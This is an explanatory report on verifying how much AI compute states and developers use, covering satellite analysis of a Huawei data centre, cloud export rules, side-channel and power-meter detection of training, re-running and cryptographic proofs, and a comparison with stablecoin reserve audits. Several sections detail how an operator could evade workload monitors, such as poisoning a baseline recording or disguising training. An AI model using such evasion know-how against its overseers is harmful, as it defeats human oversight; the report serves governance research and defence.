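Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually visible from above. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from its cooling equipment, without the company's help.

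Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and examined the cooling units on and around the buildings. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone had so few cooling towers that they probably did not contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of the units to calculate that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

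Cottier and Bye then checked whether the buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning when the satellite took the picture. They concluded that three of the buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips entered service four months after sale. They put the numbers at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American chips, they converted the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The usual method, explained in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide a chip's peak rate for eight-bit numbers by the H100's.

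The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. If Huawei declared 10,000 H100-equivalents at the site, the estimate would be strong evidence against the declaration. If Huawei declared 40,000, the declaration would fall within the range, even though the best estimate is 41,000 higher. That difference is about the size of the gap in the supply-chain example, and it is enough compute to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An estimate like this can expose a very large understatement but could easily miss a smaller one that still matters.

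It also depends partly on sales figures. If Huawei had secretly made more efficient chips and installed them at Horinger, Cottier and Bye would have underestimated the buildings' capacity. They checked their result against estimated production and found that by August the site had used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold. That makes their figure plausible, but it also means roughly 800,000 of the chips were somewhere else. To complete a supply-chain balance, someone would have to find those as well.

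Huawei had published documents about Horinger, so the site was not hidden, and Cottier and Bye knew where to look. They also searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. They would probably have missed a cluster inside a disguised factory far from any hub.

A very large cluster would be difficult to disguise because of the power it needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power use of the equipment now running there at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster with the capacity of a million H100s would need 2.1 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. But 40,000 actual H100s draw only about 28 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A large industrial plant can use that much, and an owner could divide the chips among ten sites using about 3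 megawatts each. Satellite images and electricity records are much less useful at that scale.

### Employees, intelligence agencies and inspections on demand

The people involved in a secret cluster would be harder to conceal than a small building. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google's Gemini. A secret cluster would also involve builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants. Some ways of hiding it would bring in even more people. For example, few companies know how to build a data center underwater, so anyone hiding a cluster there would probably have to hire one of them.

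The formula for finding a missing chip in a random sample also gives the chance that someone will report a violation, if everyone who knows about it decides independently. If 300 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 95%. It drops to 26% if only 30 people know, or if 300 know but each has a 0.1% chance of reporting. A government can reduce both the number of people who know and the chance that each reports by choosing a few loyal people, watching them closely and telling each one very little. It can also frighten all of them at once, so their decisions would not be independent. Baker and colleagues add that automating AI research could reduce the number of people involved.

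To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. All visits would be the same length, so a long conversation would not reveal who had made a report. Employees could check the parts of the declaration they know about, which might expose an omission they were unaware of. The verifier could also offer money or asylum, but should pay only when other evidence confirms the report, to discourage false accusations.

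Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, and other countries may then suspect that the accusation is political. Unlike an accountant, who has to keep evidence to support an opinion, a government may ask others to accept its conclusion without showing them any.

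A tip or a suspicious image is most useful if inspectors can visit the site in question. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. A country that makes such a demand is publicly accusing another of cheating, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

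Baker and colleagues would have the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or company more closely, and only then request more intrusive access. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the suspect switch off its clusters during the investigation. That would stop a violation on declared chips, but a state with an undeclared cluster could switch off its declared ones and keep the hidden one running.

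### Chips rented abroad

A developer can also hold very few chips and rent the rest abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that put China's remote access to foreign computing capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, more than 12 times the estimate for Horinger. The same report included a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

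A perfect count of the chips on Chinese territory would miss all of this capacity. The supply-chain balance would also miss it if the foreign cloud companies declared their chips honestly, because no chips would be missing and the error would be in who was using them. A verifier would therefore need a second balance, comparing the chip-hours that cloud companies supply with those their customers declare. The verifier would also need the cooperation of the countries that host the data centres, because chips in a country outside the agreement might not appear in any declaration.

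The United States has tried to control this trade through export law since 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. The rule is intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

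Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with eight-bit numbers, that is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. In a year at 40% utilisation, they could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold for systemic risk.

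The limit is low enough to cover any single rental that could support a leading training run. A customer might get around it by dividing the work among providers. Fifty providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same customer and stay below the threshold. Together, those 35,000 chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about 83 days if the customer could coordinate them efficiently. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network. It is not obvious whether this would include separate companies connected only by a customer's software, and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule combines sites. The comment period ends in January 2027.

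Data centres already supplying such customers must obtain a licence by mid-February to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. But the same chips may be able to train other models, so someone would have to check that an exempt customer was using them only for recommendations.

The rule does not require any developer to declare its compute. It would help show whether a declaration is complete mainly because licence applications and customer checks will create records that the developer does not control. ChinaTalk argues that without identity checks on cloud customers, the US government cannot know how China is using compute. If the new records are accurate, a regulator could start with them and look for each large rental in the customer's declaration, as an auditor starts with a supplier's invoice. A company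 that used a front company could still avoid detection. The forecast that ServerNews relayed also came out before the rule, so it is too early to tell how much of the trade will stop or become hidden.

### How much could a determined state hide?

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could rely on finding secret data centres. They expect improvements in distributed training, in which several sites train one model, to let many small data centres do the work of a large one. A group of 5,000 chips might look harmless, but eight such groups would make up the 40,000 in the supply-chain example. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and might extend monitoring to fairly small data centres.

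Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about verification as a whole, and think states could eventually detect large violations even by a determined government. They class satellite images and searches of suspect sites as supplementary, because a careful state could evade both. They put more weight on chip records, employees and intelligence, which could work even if the chips were spread over many places.

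The two papers therefore disagree less about hidden buildings than about how much confidence the other evidence can provide. The optimists have the better case when a cluster has the capacity of a million H100s, since the owner would have to hide gigawatts of power and cooling as well as a huge number of chip purchases. The doubters have the better case when 40,000 chips are divided among ten sites, because satellites would probably miss them and a verifier would depend on complete sales records or on someone willing to talk. Nobody has yet shown that either would be reliable against a state that makes its own chips and closely watches the people involved.

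Better training methods will make the task harder. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in two years a violator would need about 4,400 chips to do what takes 40,000 today. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They think verification could still give governments time to study the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become widely available.

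## Can anyone confirm how much compute went to training and how much to inference?

A verifier who had found every chip a developer could use would still not know what the chips were doing. An operator can use the same H100 to train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon just by loading a different program.

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, though in training the chip also updates the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart consider chips built only for inference as a way to tell the two apart, but warn that developers could probably convert some of today's inference chips to training without much effort.

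Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips says it spent two-thirds of their time last quarter on inference. At 40% utilisation, the remaining third would be enough for about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If the developer had instead spent two-thirds of the time on training, it could have done 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector's chip count and a cloud provider's bill would be the same in either case, so neither could confirm the declared split.

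The declaration also has to give its unit, such as chip-hours or FLOP. Inference often achieves lower utilisation than training, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If training ran at 40% utilisation and inference at 10%, a developer that spent a third of its chip-hours on training would have used two-thirds of its FLOP on it, and could truthfully report either share.

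Some work is both training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Generating the answers is inference, but its purpose is training. A rule that limited training would have to classify this work, or developers would classify it themselves.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, to be used over the next four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 both of its leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

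Outsiders could not check the promise while it was in force, and the evidence came from people inside the company. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power at the time and could have confirmed how much it provided, but its bills would not have shown which team used the chips.

The wording would also have made the promise hard to audit, because an accountant would first have needed a definition of "compute secured." If OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023, a fifth of them for four years would be 40,000 chip-years. But if "compute secured" meant one year's output from the chips, a fifth of it would be 10,000 chip-years, or an average of 2,500 chips over the four years. In either case, the team's share of OpenAI's total would have shrunk as the company acquired more chips, because the promise covered only what it had already secured.

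### Bills and allocation logs

The least intrusive evidence comes from records that companies already keep. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud providers would support their compute totals with bills and allocation logs, which record the machines each customer had and when. They suggest limiting the audits to customers who use more than a set number of GPU-hours and are in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

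They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that it offers real assurance but a sophisticated company could evade it. They acknowledge that a dishonest provider could falsify the records it supplies. Even a genuine log may not show whether chips were used for training or inference. A customer that reserves 10,000 closely linked chips for 60 days may be training a large model, but a popular chatbot can also occupy thousands of chips for months.

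The developer's scheduling software has more detailed records, because it assigns chips to each team's jobs. An accountant could have tested OpenAI's promise by adding up the Superalignment team's chip-hours, comparing them with the agreed total, and checking all teams' chip-hours against Microsoft's bill. OpenAI could have mislabelled another team's jobs as Superalignment work, but the Superalignment team would have known roughly how many chips it was getting. A sensor would have been much less useful, because a safety experiment and a product experiment can run the same program.

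### Recognising training from electric current

A chip's electric current varies with the program it runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. The current was especially recognisable when the chip updated the model's parameters.

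*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector prepared for other disguises, but not the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which diluted a light form of training that adjusts relatively few parameters, detection fell to between 48% and 88%. A second test, which looked for individual parameter updates, raised detection to at least 98%.

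*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) detects training from the chip's own readings, so no probe has to be installed. Kimpson reports 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU, but only 43% against the most effective disguise. A verifier would also have to trust readings from hardware that the operator controls.

Kimpson tested a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart had suggested. The verifier gets temporary access to the operator's machines, confirms that they are running permitted work, and records the current. It then treats any current that doesn't resemble the recording as suspicious. The verifier doesn't have to anticipate every disguise, because hidden training has to look like the particular work the operator declared.

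On one H200 running a small language model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson also hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would need a way to combine the chips' readings before sending anyone to investigate.

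The weak point is the original recording, which sets the alarm's threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in total, to the 340 windows used to set it. The monitor then missed every window of one kind of hidden training, in which training and inference shared the chip. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work than before, so it would have seemed to be working well. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so testing it with that would not have exposed the problem either. An operator who added training to the recording would be preparing for it much as Tether prepared for the evening when its accountants checked its bank balance.

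### The rhythm of a training run

A probe on every chip would be expensive, and detailed measurements can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from the magnetic field around a GPU. A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be cheaper and reveal less.

Large training runs draw power in a cycle that such a meter may be able to detect. Thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange results. The cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this cycle using a method borrowed from sonar that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed only two meter readings a second.

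Only one of eight ways to hide training defeated the meter in five-minute observations. When the operator varied the amount of work in each cycle enough, up to 73% of those observations missed the training. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. Hiding also made learning less efficient. In small experiments, training a model to the same standard took 93% to 267% more compute, so a run that would normally take 10^26 FLOP might take 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

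These results come from simulated power readings, not a real data centre. The simulation assumes that the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter passes the signal on unchanged, although batteries or power supplies might smooth it out. The meter detects a regular cycle of work, which programs other than training can also produce. The method is promising for a yes-or-no question about one large training run, but it does not measure how the rest of the computing time was divided.

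### How much work fits under a power reading

It is difficult for a verifier to avoid classifying programs by measuring total energy and checking that the declared work explains it, because the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even among sixteen-bit operations, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules because some numbers make more of the chip's transistors switch than others.

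An operator can exploit this range. It runs the declared work on numbers that take little energy, lets the verifier assume that they took more, and spends the difference on hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, the hidden work can be no larger than the smaller of these limits:

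energy limit = *h* × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) ÷ hidden cost + overhead

time limit = (1 − *h*) × relative speed of the hidden work

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The overhead term covers uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from its calculations. The worst case for the verifier occurs when *h* is 0.42. Hidden eight-bit operations cost as little as 0.51 picojoules and run twice as fast as the declared sixteen-bit ones, so:

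energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. That figure is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the operator can achieve all the lowest energy figures at once, and the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing. Real work on part of a language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Changing only that value in the formula lowers the result to about 40%.

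The researchers also demonstrated an evasion by running pairs of programs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of capacity, so pessimistic assumptions alone do not explain the problem.

The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that any hidden work resembled the language-model calculations in the experiment. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without knowing the clock speed, a verifier who re-ran the work would still face a limit of about 100%.

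### The recomputation gap

Even a perfect count of operations could differ from an honest declaration. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations may come from repeated calculations. During training, a chip produces intermediate results that it will need again later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again.

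Declared figures are usually estimated at six operations per parameter for each piece of text, which counts the forward pass through the model once. The forward pass takes two of those six operations, so a chip that repeats all of it does eight, a third more than the estimate. Scher and Thiergart's 50% is higher, so reaching it would take further repetition or some other overhead.

Now suppose a developer has enough memory to store all the intermediate results, so it doesn't need to recompute any. It declares 10^25 FLOP, uses another 5 × 10^24 for a secret project, and tells the verifier that the difference was recomputation. The total is the same as in the honest case. On a declared run of 10^26 FLOP, a 50% allowance would leave room for 5 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared compute, which is five times the European threshold for systemic risk.

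Even if developers had to report every operation, the verifier would still have to check that the repeated work was necessary. Baker and colleagues suggest obtaining code that runs at the original speed and comparing its performance with what the hardware should achieve. If a declared job ran much more slowly than it should have, the chips may have been doing something else. This comparison requires a good estimate of the fastest possible speed, which is difficult when utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%. A developer could also make the declared job seem larger by adding useless calculations, which it never performed, to the code it submits.

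Limiting the connections between chips would avoid this accounting. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. A group can answer text questions on its own, but a large training run has to exchange updates among many groups. For Llama 3.1, one full set of updates would be about as large as the model's 810-gigabyte file. Sending it over a link that carried 0.4 megabytes a second, enough for about 100,000 tokens of text, would take more than three weeks.

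The verifier would need to inspect and watch the cables but not see any code. Scher and Thiergart thought states could introduce such limits within a year. The method may weaken as developers find ways to train with less communication. If they cut the data they exchange a thousandfold, each exchange would take 34 minutes, which a patient developer might accept. The limits could also hinder legitimate work with images and video.

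### A small share of a large fleet

Random errors matter less as a fleet grows. If each chip's meter were off by 5% in a random direction, the errors would nearly cancel across 100,000 chips, and the total would be off by less than 0.02%. Hidden work doesn't cancel, because an operator who can hide 5% on one chip can hide it on all of them.

The table shows how much work an unexplained share would represent over 90 days, for chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 5.9% and 41% figures on individual A100s and give no figures for a whole data centre, so applying them to a fleet is only an illustration.

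| Unexplained share of peak capacity | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5.9% | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 41% | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

A tolerance for unexplained compute that seems strict for a small company could be useless for one of the largest. An unexplained 5.9% of capacity amounts to less than half the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a company with 10,000 chips, but more than four times the American threshold of 10^26 for one with a million. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on a million chips, the verifier would have to explain all but 0.13% of their capacity.

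### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A verifier with more access can check declared work by repeating some of it. For training, the verifier picks random pairs of consecutive model snapshots the developer saved during the run and repeats the training between them. If the result matches the later snapshot, that part of the record is probably genuine. For inference, the verifier picks customers' questions at random and checks whether the declared model gives the recorded answers.

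The sampling works as it does for missing chips, so 299 random checks would probably expose a training record in which 1% of the segments were false. In a record with 100,000 segments, that means repeating about 0.3% of the work.

Checking only a sample of segments would miss some forgeries. For example, a developer could join records from different training runs and present them as one, so that nearly every segment was genuine and errors appeared only at the few joins. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running a low-compute test on every segment as well, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. They also warn that a developer could submit "training" code that copies in answers prepared earlier. Researchers have tested defences against several of these tricks, but only to a limited extent.

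Honest work may fail to match too, because the same program can produce slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. The verifier must either remove this variation or know how much to expect.

The main obstacle is secrecy, because the verifier's computer needs the developer's code, parameters and training data. Baker and colleagues suggest a small, isolated computing cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would make sure the machines could be trusted, and the developer would make sure only the agreed result left the cluster. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one to five years to develop.

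Re-running a declared job gives the clearest evidence of whether it was training or inference, because the verifier has the program. However, it cannot show that the record includes every job, so a developer could accurately declare 80% of its work, omit the rest, and pass every check.

### Accounting for everything that leaves the machines

Hidden work is of little use to a developer unless the results leave the machines, so several recent proposals try to control what data gets out. Verifiers would isolate a group of chips so that all communication passed through monitored cables, then check whether the declared work accounted for the outgoing data.

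In the process that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes, devices on the cables hash all the traffic, and only the hashes go to the verifier. The developer keeps the data and a list of what it claims each part contains. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must enter the matching data into a secure computer inside its own facility. That computer repeats the declared job, and if the result matches the recorded output, the data was what the developer claimed.

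*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how much of the outgoing text a permitted program can't predict. The better the program predicts the text, the less room there is for a hidden message. If the unexplained part were 1,000 bits a second, an 810-gigabyte model would take about 205 years to send out, but a short answer from a hidden model could get out in seconds. The method is therefore a much better defence against smuggling out a trained model than against secretly asking one a question.

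Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use passive glass splitters to copy the signals in optical cables. Both sides can inspect the splitters and check the results on their own processors, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Guards and cameras would still be necessary, because someone could bypass the cables by carrying out a drive.

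None of these systems is in operation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. The *system overview* sets a cost target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The overview leaves open whether a data centre can explain nearly all its ordinary traffic, which includes software updates, file transfers and remote logins as well as answers to customers.

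Even if the system worked perfectly, it would not show how many hours the chips spent on training. The chips could be used to train a secret model that never left them. That might be acceptable under a treaty, but a company that had promised a certain share of its compute to safety research could not use the system to prove it had kept its promise.

### Proofs of training

Cryptographers want to go further and let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the model. The zero-knowledge proofs that some crypto exchanges use for customer balances could in principle do this, but training involves far more calculation. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such a proof would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. One earlier system needed about 250 seconds to prove a single step of light training on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a million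 steps would take almost eight years.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only random parts of the training run. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the model's design and Merkle roots for its data and starting parameters, like the root that commits an exchange to its list of debts. During training, it publishes more roots for intermediate results, while a device on the network independently records the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it and proves that the result matches the published roots.

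The chips must produce exactly the same result each time, which slows them down. On eight H100s training a seven-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was 1.6% to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of about 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Generating the proofs would add to that. They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

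The measured overhead is encouraging, but the model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The design does not yet cover common techniques such as reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and using only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. One common way of dividing a model among chips would lose 64% to 89% of its communication speed with existing software. As with an exchange's Merkle tree, the proof covers only what the developer entered, so it could show that a declared run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP without revealing a second run that the developer left out.

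Hardware could produce similar evidence if chips signed a record of each job. Baker and colleagues say a limited version already exists, but they doubt current chips are secure enough to resist a government. Researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's relevant security features in 2024. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to deploy. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a secure processor beside each existing chip. They think engineers could design and test such a processor in under two years.

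### What a bank's reply settles

An accountant can confirm an issuer's balance with a single reply from the issuer's bank. The bank recorded every payment as it happened, and it owes the issuer the money, so overstating the balance could cost it. The accountant doesn't need to know what the issuer plans to do with the cash.

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can give a similar reply about chip-hours. But it may not know what the customer's programs did, and it has no financial reason to find out. The verifier has to build up the answer from evidence that was never meant for the purpose:

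| Evidence | What the verifier must trust | Secrets exposed | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank confirmation of cash | The bank | The balance | Routine |
| Bills and allocation logs | The provider's or developer's records | Customers and their usage | Records exist; nobody uses the audits for export control |
| Current probe on a chip | The probe and the original recording | Possibly parts of the model's design | Laboratory tests on single chips |
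| Power meter on a data centre | The meter and its wiring | The pattern of power use | Simulations |
| Re-running a sample | A cluster that both sides guard | Code, parameters and data, inside the cluster | Limited experiments |
| Hashes of outgoing traffic | Its own processors, inspected cables and guards | Almost none if the isolation works | Designs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and a network recorder | Almost none | Parts measured on a small model |

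Combining these methods helps because they miss different things. Re-running can confirm declared jobs, and a power meter may detect a large training run that the developer left off its list. With both methods, a verifier could plausibly become confident that a data centre had not carried out a large training run last month. Even then, confirming that exactly two-thirds of its compute went to inference would be much harder, because any unexplained compute could have gone to either training or inference.

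## What has made reserve checks stronger, and would it work for compute?

Recent reforms restrict token reserves to assets that an accountant can easily confirm, such as bank balances. American law will also make executives personally responsible for the figures. These reforms offer a better model for compute than the reports Tether published in 2017 and 2018.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on dollar tokens, was enacted on 18 July 2025 and takes effect on 18 January 2027. The text, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, requires a licensed issuer to hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens. The reserves can consist of cash, bank deposits payable on demand, US Treasury securities maturing within 93 days, overnight loans secured by Treasuries, and a few close equivalents.

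That list would have ruled out the commodity fund in TrueUSD's reserve, whatever the issuer called it. It also makes reserves much easier to value. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, a Treasury bill with 93 days left would lose only about 0.25% of its value, so even a month-old price would be nearly right.

The Act also bars issuers from pledging or reusing reserve assets, with narrow exceptions such as raising cash to meet redemptions. Issuers may do little besides issuing and redeeming tokens and managing the reserve, which leaves fewer places to hide a debt like Alameda's. Regulators can also limit how much of its reserve an issuer keeps at one bank. Circle's problem in March 2023 was that it kept too much at one. However, Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Act exempts issuers from the capital standards for traditional banks. Regulators will write lighter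 standards for them, so an issuer's surplus may still be small.

Every month, an issuer must publish the number of its tokens and the make-up of its reserve, including where custodians hold each type of asset. An accounting firm registered with the PCAOB must examine the report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify to their regulator that it is accurate. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces the same criminal penalties as one who certifies false accounts for a public company. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the offence was wilful.

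Issuers with more than $50 billion of tokens must also publish annual accounts, audited to PCAOB standards, unless they already report to the SEC as public companies. These accounts must disclose dealings with related companies, a requirement that might have exposed Tether's transfers to Bitfinex. Anchorage's USAT, which had about 175 million redeemable tokens at the end of July 2026, would have to grow nearly 300-fold to reach the $50 billion threshold.

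### The rules as of December 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on 21 October 2026. The rule covers reserves, redemption, audits, custody and foreign issuers, but leaves money laundering and sanctions for later (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). It is more than 700 pages long and will probably set the baseline for other federal and state regulators, according to Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules*. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) was still asking for comments on its own two proposals in late September.

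Issuers under the OCC will also have to file weekly and quarterly reports. If the White House budget office approves the forms, the first weekly report will be for 25 January 2027 and the first quarterly one for 31 March, according to *OCC Finalizes Weekly and Quarterly Reporting Forms for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The OCC's June proposal (2026) treated the weekly data as confidential. Under the OCC's proposed rule, the agency would also inspect most issuers itself at least once a year, according to *GENIUS Act*, a summary by the law firm Dechert.

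The weekly reports matter because the monthly ones have the same weakness as Tether's 2017 check: the issuer knows the date in advance. An issuer that had to report every week could hide a lasting shortfall only by keeping borrowed cash or borrowing it again each week. Nobody yet knows how well any of these rules will work, because the Act has not taken effect.

### American criteria and European audits

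The Act leaves an important gap in the monthly examinations by letting management choose its own criteria, as Johanns (2025) points out in *What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants?* Johanns teaches accounting at the University of Texas and used to manage audit risk at the accounting firm PwC.

The AICPA's criteria for stablecoin reports fill much of that gap. They define which tokens holders can redeem, which assets are available to pay for them, and how to compare the two. The newer part covers controls, including those over who can create tokens. These controls can help stop an employee from creating tokens without permission and causing a shortfall the day after a clean report, which counting the reserve can't do. The Act does not require issuers to use these criteria.

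The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to asset-backed tokens since June 2024. Only banks and licensed electronic money companies may issue tokens tied to a single currency. The electronic money companies must keep at least 30% of the money they receive in bank deposits and put the rest in safe, liquid assets. Issuers of tokens backed by gold or a mixture of assets must publish what the reserve contains every month and have it independently audited every six months.

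American and European rules differ on what makes a reserve safe. The American law lets an issuer keep almost everything in Treasury securities, while the European one requires issuers to keep part of the money in banks, which can fail. European regulators can also delay publication of an audit's result if publishing it might hurt token holders or the financial system. A delay could prevent a panic, but it would withhold the information from holders when they most needed it.

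### KPMG's audit of Tether

On 13 August 2026, Tether announced that KPMG's US firm had given an unqualified opinion on its 2025 accounts, meaning the auditors had no reservations about them. *Tether Completes First Big Four Audit as KPMG Signs Off* (Pratt, 2026) reports that KPMG tested transactions, systems, valuations and ownership records, and physically counted and inspected every gold bar. On 31 December 2025, the reserve exceeded Tether's liabilities by $6.814 billion.

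This was much stronger evidence than any of Tether's earlier reports, because it covered the whole company's debts as well as its reserve. An auditor who tests a year's transactions is also much harder to mislead than one who compares balances on a single evening.

However, the surplus changed quickly after the end of the year:

| Date | Basis of the figure | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | BDO's attestation | $6.3 billion |
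| 31 December 2025 | KPMG's audit | $6.8 billion |
| End of March 2026 | Quarterly attestation | $8.2 billion |
| End of June 2026 | BDO's attestation | $4.1 billion |

When Tether announced the result, the audited figures were more than seven months old. By the end of June the surplus had fallen to just over two cents per dollar of tokens. Pratt adds that the June report left out the dollar values of Tether's gold and bitcoin, so readers could not tell how much of the fall came from prices. The two figures for December also differ by about half a billion dollars, which is less than 0.3% of the reserve but about 8% of the surplus. The lower figure comes from Tether's announcement of BDO's attestation.

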